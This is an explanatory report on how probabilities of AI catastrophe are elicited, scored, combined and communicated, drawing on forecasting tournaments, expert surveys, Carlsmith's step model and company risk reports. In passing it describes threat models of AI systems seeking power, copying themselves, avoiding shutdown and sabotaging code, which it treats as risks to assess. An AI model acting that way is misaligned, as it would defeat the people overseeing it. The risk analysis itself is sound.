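Forecasters can also state a probability directly, without using a model. Researchers have gathered many such estimates for AI, and some differ more than a hundredfold on the same question, so it matters how the researchers asked and whether later events can show who was right.

### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes the design in a post written with the institute. The 169 participants were 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written arguments with a team, and the institute paid prizes for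 good arguments.

Nobody can pay a forecaster today for being right about 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. These were the median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
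| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

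Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave practical reasons why the discussions may have changed few minds. They said that other people's notes were often hasty, that feedback could take more than a week, and that written comments are a poor way to persuade anyone. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group from the start. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore the median of about 30 people who chose to join and mostly stayed.

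The best performers at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. For extinction by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

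### Two camps look for what would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a "concerned" group of domain experts and a "skeptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Over the project, the concerned group's median fell from the 25% that Lohn cites to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, leaving them still about 170-fold apart.

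80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics and the concerned group both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics tended to expect gradual change, which would leave people time to respond. Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agreed, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

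The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could shift their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The result is discouraging for efforts to use agreed precursors to bring optimists and pessimists together soon, though it comes from 22 people and a two-month search.

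The wording of the event also affected these estimates. When the institute asked about the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, although nobody's opinions had changed.

### Newer panels and larger surveys

The largest surveys ask people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The median chance they gave of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI was 5%, and the median was the same among those who had hardly thought about the subject. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it, so the 5% probably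 isn't the result of worried researchers being more likely to respond.

Differences in knowledge may explain some of the spread in researchers' estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such concepts. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

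The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises, tied the question to how fast AI develops. The event was again the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and the median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
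|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine the two rows into one estimate, a reader needs the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier reported 23% for the rapid scenario as if it were a probability, but corrected the wording after criticism in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like that scenario. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be slower could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

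The ranking of the groups reversed for a much smaller event. The superforecasters, who thought AI extinction very unlikely, still gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The experts gave 62%, and the public 35%.

The highest near-term estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. In each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Assuming no one adds AI-specific safeguards, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, they gave dangerous capabilities 12% and none of the 24 risks less than 5%.

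Tournament experts had given 0.35% for 2030, about a sixtieth of that 21.5%, but they were estimating the chance of an event that would kill some 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Harms at these thresholds are not equally rare. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million, and by that measure a million deaths is a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways for a harm to become catastrophic, and that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below 10%.

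The probabilities of the 18 risks can't be added up either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% likely. But the risks share causes and overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the other catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would be no more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability.

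### Why small probabilities move with the question

Evidence that format matters comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside its tournament. Some respondents were told the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percent.

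The scale and the examples changed at the same time, so nobody knows which change affected the answers. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind people of lotteries. The examples might also have pulled answers down because they were so rare. One reader suggested testing this by offering odds with everyday comparisons, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

Psychologists have known for decades that people handle very small probabilities badly. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but overestimate it when someone asks them to think about it, so asking for an estimate distorts it. Estimates also suffer from a mechanical bias called the end-of-scale effect, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* lists among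 the reasons why forecasts are not extreme enough. Errors near zero have much more room to go up than down. Suppose ten people all believe a risk is 0.1%, and nine write that down while the tenth carelessly writes 10%. The average is 1.09%, and no slip in the other direction could have cancelled the error, because the lowest possible answer is zero.

Most of these studies report the median, which removes the effect of one careless answer but doesn't correct the result if most people shade their answers upwards. Survey researchers also ask the same thing in several ways to see whether the answers hold. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The medians were all 5% or 10%, but the version covering every route got 5%, while a narrower version, in which the catastrophe had to come from humans losing control of AI, got 10%.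 One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because the broader version includes the narrower one.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods by its lead researcher, argues that respondents who wrote "5%" did not mean a tiny number. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny numbers. People who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, although they have had more time to notice a mistake. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents generally meant much smaller numbers. It is weaker against the possibility that people with no firm view choose about 5% because it feels like "unlikely, but take it seriously."

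The obvious test is to try both formats on AI experts and superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for them, since the experts had settled views and the superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a millionfold effect could shrink a lot and still matter. When the institute reported the tournament's first results, it still listed better methods for low probabilities as future work.

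### Why scoring settles so little

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and a score then shows who is better. This is usually the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose Anna says 1% and Ben says 0.1%, and the event doesn't happen. Anna scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and Ben scores 0.001² = 0.000001. The difference of about 0.0001 is tiny compared with the differences on ordinary questions, where scores of 0.1 or 0.2 are common.

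Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of evidence. A non-event has a probability of 0.99 if Anna is right and 0.999 if Ben is, so it favours Ben by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or 1.009. To favour him by 20 to 1, the number of non-events n must satisfy

1.00909^n = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln 1.00909 ≈ 331.

That means 331 independent questions on which they disagree by the same amount and the event never happens. Even if Ben is right, there is a 28% chance that the event happens at least once in 331 questions. One occurrence favours Anna tenfold, and it takes another 254 non-events to offset it.

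Forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked on only one question, compared with 331. Suppose someone trusts the concerned group's estimate of 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally. If no existential catastrophe happens by 2100, their confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50% to 55.5%. With the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38%, confidence in the lower one should rise to 50.7%. Human extinction would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but nobody would be alive to use it. A narrower event with a nearer date is a better test only if the forecasters disagree about it, and on most near-term questions they don't.

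Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring avoids the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting what others think, but those predictions are evidence about the truth only if the group's collective view is close to it.

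### What the first results showed

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The resolved questions concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across this and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Plants that remove carbon from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32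 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. Always predicting "no" scores very well on such questions until one of the events occurs, and a default record from good years has the same weakness. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than most individuals and somewhat more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

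The correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-range views to trust, although the institute had hoped it would.

The superforecasters' mistakes on AI should lower our trust in their 0.38% a little. They misjudged the speed of progress, so a fair correction is to ask what the same people would estimate if progress were fast. The institute did this in a survey after the tournament. Supposing that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because not everyone answered the survey.) Under that assumption, the gap between the groups narrows from about ninefold to sixfold. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems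 would do and how people would respond, which none of the 38 questions tested.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into stages, estimate each one, and multiply. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 gave probabilities for six steps by 2070. They concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

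| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making safe ones is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
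| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Dividing the estimate into steps lets a critic say which step is wrong. The table also separates a disaster costing over $1 trillion (14%) from an existential one (5%), which people often discuss as if they were the same. Carlsmith later raised the 5% estimate to above 10%.

The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that nobody knows such probabilities exactly. It replaced each single number with a distribution of estimates, repeatedly drew one value at random from each distribution, and multiplied the values in each set. In most of these simulations, the risk was much lower than the product of the average estimates, and a few simulations accounted for nearly all the risk. The essay took this as a reason to think the usual figures were too high.

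A small example shows where the result comes from and why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the best estimate of each step's probability is 50%. Multiplying the four estimates gives 6.25%. Now suppose the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so the average is still 50%.

| What we know about each step | Median risk | Mean risk |
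|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Either 40% or 60%, independently | 5.8% | 6.25% |
| Either 10% or 90%, independently | 0.8% | 6.25% |
| Either 10% or 90%, the same for all four | Anywhere from 0.01% to 66% | 33% |

In the third row, one world in 16 has all four steps at 90%, for a risk of 0.9⁴, or 66%. That world accounts for about two-thirds of the mean. The typical world has two high steps and two low ones, for a risk of 0.8%. More uncertainty therefore greatly lowers the median but does not change the mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

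The mean is the right measure of how likely the catastrophe is. If someone assigns a one in 16 chance to a world where the risk is 66%, that world alone contributes 4.1 percentage points to their overall probability of catastrophe, whatever the risk in a typical world. The median indicates what the risk will probably turn out to be once we know more. That is useful for deciding how much to spend on research into the risk, and *Dissolving AI Risk* is more convincing on that point.

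In the last row, the steps share their uncertainty. If one unknown fact makes all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the mean rises from 6.25% to 33%, just as correlation between bonds raised the risk of senior tranches. For AI, that fact might be how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers. The forecaster's temperament may have a similar effect. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, so general pessimism or optimism probably affects every step of a person's chain. Steps can also be negatively correlated. If AI systems are visibly hard to control, governments may be quicker to stop people using them. If one of two steps always has a probability of 10% and the other 90%, but we don't know which is which, the chance of both happening is 9%. If each step were equally likely to be 10% or 90%,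 independently of the other, the average would be 25%.

Splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make the estimate too low, because people avoid probabilities near 100% for the same reason they avoid those near zero. If six steps each deserve 99%, their product is 94%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each 90% gets 53%, and adding more steps lowers the result further. Asking directly about a rare event has the opposite bias, since avoiding probabilities near zero pushes the answer up. A forecaster who tries both methods and gets 5% from one and 0.5% from the other learns roughly how much the estimate depends on the method.

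## Stating the uncertainty

Two people can put a risk at 5% on very different evidence. Suppose Emma has seen a type of valve fail in 50 of 1,000 tests. Felix has never seen this valve tested and guesses 5%, with about as much confidence as if he had seen one failure in 20 tests. If the next 20 tests produce no failures, Emma's estimate should fall to 4.9% and Felix's to 2.5%. A failure on the next test would instead raise Emma's to 5.1% and Felix's to 9.5%.

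Emma and Felix would accept the same bet on a single test. Over 20 tests, Emma should put the probability of at least one failure at 64%, but Felix should put it at only 51%, because he thinks the valve might be almost perfect. A reader who sees only "5%" can't tell which of them gave it, and most estimates of AI catastrophe are like Felix's.

### Three ways to show the evidence

Emma and Felix could each state a distribution over the probability itself, which statisticians call a second-order distribution. Using Beta distributions, which bankers use for default rates, the middle 90% of Emma's runs from 3.9% to 6.2% and Felix's from 0.3% to 14.6%. But Felix had to choose the shape of his distribution, and nothing he knows about valves supports one shape over another. Lohn makes this objection to probability distributions for AI risk, arguing that they impose a structure analysts can rarely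 justify.

Felix could avoid choosing a shape by giving only an interval, such as 0.3% to 15%, though he would still have to guess its ends. Intervals are easy to read, but they widen quickly in calculations. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability between 10% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is between 1% and 25%. If nobody knows how the steps are related, the chance of both is between 0% and 50%, since one step might rule out the other or always bring it about.

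The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, pairs a likelihood with a rating of confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the experts agree. Emma would report 5% with high confidence and Felix 5% with low confidence.

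The IPCC defines its likelihood terms numerically, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The scale is too coarse at the bottom for catastrophes, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely," covers everything from 0 to 1%. A one in a million risk and a one in 200 risk would get the same label. IPCC author teams have also differed in how they relate confidence to likelihood, and a low confidence rating doesn't show whether an estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

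### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C), how certain they are that it won't (N), and how much they don't know (I). The three add up to 1. For the die with one star, two blanks and three unseen faces, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N.

This way of counting works well when evidence depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect. Lohn assigns 80% belief to the suspect's guilt and none to innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person by accident. The remaining 20% is ignorance. Similarly, doubting an expert who predicts an AI catastrophe is not evidence that the catastrophe won't happen.

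Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N).

For the die this gives 1/3. Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet [for, against, ignorance] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
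| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |

An expert with the top triplet knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is random, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. An expert with the next triplet has almost no evidence either way. Both would answer "25%" if asked for a probability, so a policymaker who heard only that number would miss the difference.

The last two rows show Lohn's illustration of how the "concerned" and "skeptical" groups, whose estimates were 25% and 0.1%, could have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed about the case against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn expects, from the reasons they gave, that their beliefs did differ.

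The conversion formula is the weakest part of the proposal. It turns a trace of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], into a probability of 100%. An analyst could instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The die would then have a 5/12 chance of a star, as Anna estimated, and the second triplet in the table would give 49.9% instead of 25%. Choosing between these rules is like choosing a prior, and the evidence doesn't determine which rule to use.

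### Combining two experts who disagree

Suppose Hannah is worried about AI and gives the triplet [0.2, 0.1, 0.7], while Igor is sceptical and gives [0.1, 0.6, 0.3]. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each part of Hannah's triplet by each part of Igor's:

| | Igor: for, 0.1 | Igor: against, 0.6 | Igor: ignorance, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah: for, 0.2 | 0.02, for | 0.12, conflict | 0.06, for |
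| Hannah: against, 0.1 | 0.01, conflict | 0.06, against | 0.03, against |
| Hannah: ignorance, 0.7 | 0.07, for | 0.42, against | 0.21, ignorance |

Where one expert has evidence and the other is ignorant, the product goes to the outcome that the evidence supports. The totals are 0.15 for a catastrophe, 0.51 against, 0.21 for ignorance and 0.13 for conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1, which gives [0.17, 0.59, 0.24]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.15, 0.51, 0.34]. The combined belief in a catastrophe is 17% under Dempster's rule and 15% under Yager's, and the plausibility is 41% and 49% respectively.

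Both rules assume that Hannah and Igor have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, multiplying counts the papers twice. For that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

It matters even more what the experts mean. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and asks what to do with the other 85% and 80%. Adding a row for logarithmic pooling, the results are:

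| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

If the remainder represents ignorance, each expert adds some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, so the combined belief is higher than either expert's. If it represents certainty that no catastrophe will occur, each expert has independently found strong evidence against one, so the combined belief is lower than either expert's. Surveys that ask only for a probability can't distinguish these cases, but adding a question would take little effort. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome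 and how strong it is against it.

### Absurd combinations and hard decisions

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule discards everything else as conflict and makes the tumour certain.

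Yager's rule avoids this by giving the tumour a belief of 0.01% and assigning nearly all the rest to ignorance. Another reply is that the example depends on doctors who give each other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which no doctor should do. If the analyst treats each doctor as only 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%. This result is sensible, but the analyst has to supply the 90%. Lohn accepts that the wide variation in results between rules is an important shortcoming. AI panels face the same danger, because under Dempster's rule an expert who claims complete certainty that no catastrophe will happen overrules everyone else.

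A more practical objection is that somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a government would pay for a safeguard if the chance of a catastrophe were above 2%, and its advisers report a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Acting on the plausibility would mean paying for protection against almost any disaster that nobody can rule out, including both a catastrophe from building AI and one from failing to build it. Acting on the belief would mean waiting for strong evidence, which might come too late. The government could take a weighted average, but a 90% weight on belief gives 10% and a 99% weight gives 1.1%, so whether it buys the safeguard would depend on the weight it chose.

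Lohn proposes giving belief and plausibility alongside probability, mainly to improve communication rather than accuracy. The two added numbers can also help with some decisions. If the whole range from belief to plausibility lies on one side of the 2% threshold, the government can act without resolving the remaining uncertainty. If the range straddles the threshold, more evidence could change the decision, so research may be worth paying for. When the decision can't wait, the government needs a single number or a rule, and the triplet shows how much of that number came from evidence. This seems a fair defence, though experts have had far less practice at judging belief than probability, and nobody can check either for AI catastrophes.

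### Best estimates and prudent ones

People also confuse best estimates with prudent ones. A best estimate is the value someone expects given the evidence, while a prudent estimate is deliberately high, so that the true value is probably lower. For Tasche's portfolio, with one default among 1,000 borrowers, 0.2% is a best estimate and the 95% upper bound of 0.47% is a prudent one.

Under the Basel II rules, a bank's margin of conservatism must be "related to the likely range of errors." An upper confidence bound achieves this automatically, because it moves closer to the observed rate as the data grow:

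| Defaults | Borrowers | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |

This gives the bank a reason to collect more data. A developer that had to plan for the highest risk its evidence didn't rule out would have the same reason to run more tests.

Quoting a prudent estimate as a belief exaggerates the danger. Ten years without an AI catastrophe give an upper bound of 25.9% a year, but someone who believed that figure would have to think those ten years had only a one in twenty chance of passing without a catastrophe. The mistake can also distort priorities. Suppose a familiar danger has caused harm in 10 of 1,000 trials, and a new one has caused none in 60. The best estimate for the familiar danger is 1%, and the upper bound for the new one is 4.9%. An official who ranked the dangers by these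 numbers would put the new one first, although it might be much safer. The 4.9% bound is a good reason to study the new danger, but it gives little reason to think that danger is worse.

The reverse mistake is to treat a best estimate as a safe limit. If the true default rate were 0.2%, a group of 1,000 borrowers would still have at most one default 41% of the time. A bank that saw one default and set aside capital for a rate of 0.1% could easily have only half of what it needed. Likewise, when a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4%, the true chance could be higher. Giving both the best estimate and the upper limit, with labels, avoids both mistakes.

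### Outcomes nobody has listed

Confidence ratings and prudent margins usually concern dangers that somebody has described. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which disasters occur at random times and cause random losses. An insurer who fits this model only to past disasters in effect assigns zero probability to every kind that has not happened yet, whether or not anyone has imagined it.

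Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy called "dark speculation." Scenario writers describe possible catastrophes in detail, including the causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each scenario, and decision-makers combine the results. Each round adds some events that nobody had imagined. The proposal keeps the teams independent, which makes sense because someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to reduce exaggerated fears, since an implausible scenario is easier to recognise once somebody has to spell out its steps.

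In their model, this process gives better estimates than the historical record alone. But the underwriters still have to put a probability on an event with no history, and they won't imagine every event. An analyst can at least include a line for "something else." Suppose the listed scenarios add up to 1% a year, and in similar fields only half of the disasters that happened had been on anyone's list. The total should then be about 2%. That fraction would be hard to estimate, but leaving the line out amounts to assuming the list is complete.

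Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described eight pathways by which sabotage by its models could lead to a catastrophe, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or copying themselves to outside computers. Anthropic called the eight "sufficiently representative," meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe in general. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a company has usually prepared for the dangers on its own list. Success against them is therefore weak evidence about a danger that surprises everyone.

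### What "low" and "very low" mean

Companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible." In February 2026 it used almost the same words for Opus 4.6, and METR's reviewers agreed, repeating those words. In April, Anthropic rated the risk for a newer model "very low, but higher than for previous models." By August it had raised the rating for misalignment to "low."

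Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to these terms, and thezvi notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low," "low" and "medium." The event is also loosely defined. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in what it called the plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold, covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic addresses that definition in separate documents, so "very low" in the Risk Report does not describe the risk of an accident that kills 60 people. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material."

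Other institutions use something in between. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point to Britain's National Risk Register, which places pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. They also note that the figures AI developers publish mostly measure what a model can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

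A reader can still learn something from verbal ratings. "Not negligible" means the company doesn't think the risk can be ignored. Because the terms are ordered, a reader can also check them for consistency, since a total risk can't be lower than any of its parts. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low." Thezvi points out that the total therefore had to be at least "low." Yet Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low."

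Anthropic chose the higher word because of increased uncertainty, so "low" is closer to a cautious estimate than a best estimate. Someone comparing the reports would probably conclude that Anthropic's best estimate had risen, when the main change may have been in its confidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. It was also "less confident" in one assessment because its tests no longer registered gains in ability. Separate ratings for likelihood and confidence, like the IPCC's, would have shown which had changed.

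Verbal ratings also don't show how strong the evidence is. METR (2026) found that the February rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and that the report didn't adequately support the rating. The Claude Mythos 5 system card, which Anthropic published with the model, rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. People who had read only the summary had the wrong rating and no numerical estimate to check it against.

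A rating also depends on what the company knows at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards against biological weapons that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February report came out during that gap and rated the risk of people using its models to make known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." In August, Anthropic raised that rating to "low."

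A numerical range can convey differences in risk that "very low" leaves out. Suppose a company rates the risk of catastrophe "very low" every six months for ten years. If it means 0.1% each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the ten years is 2%. If it means 1%, the chance is 18%. Anthropic has argued that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, but a reader can't use that to work out which figure is closer without knowing how much the company thinks the benefits are worth. One reason to prefer words is that people can easily quote a number without its qualifications. Another is that a company may not agree on a number. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for AI that automates research, but a range can express disagreement.
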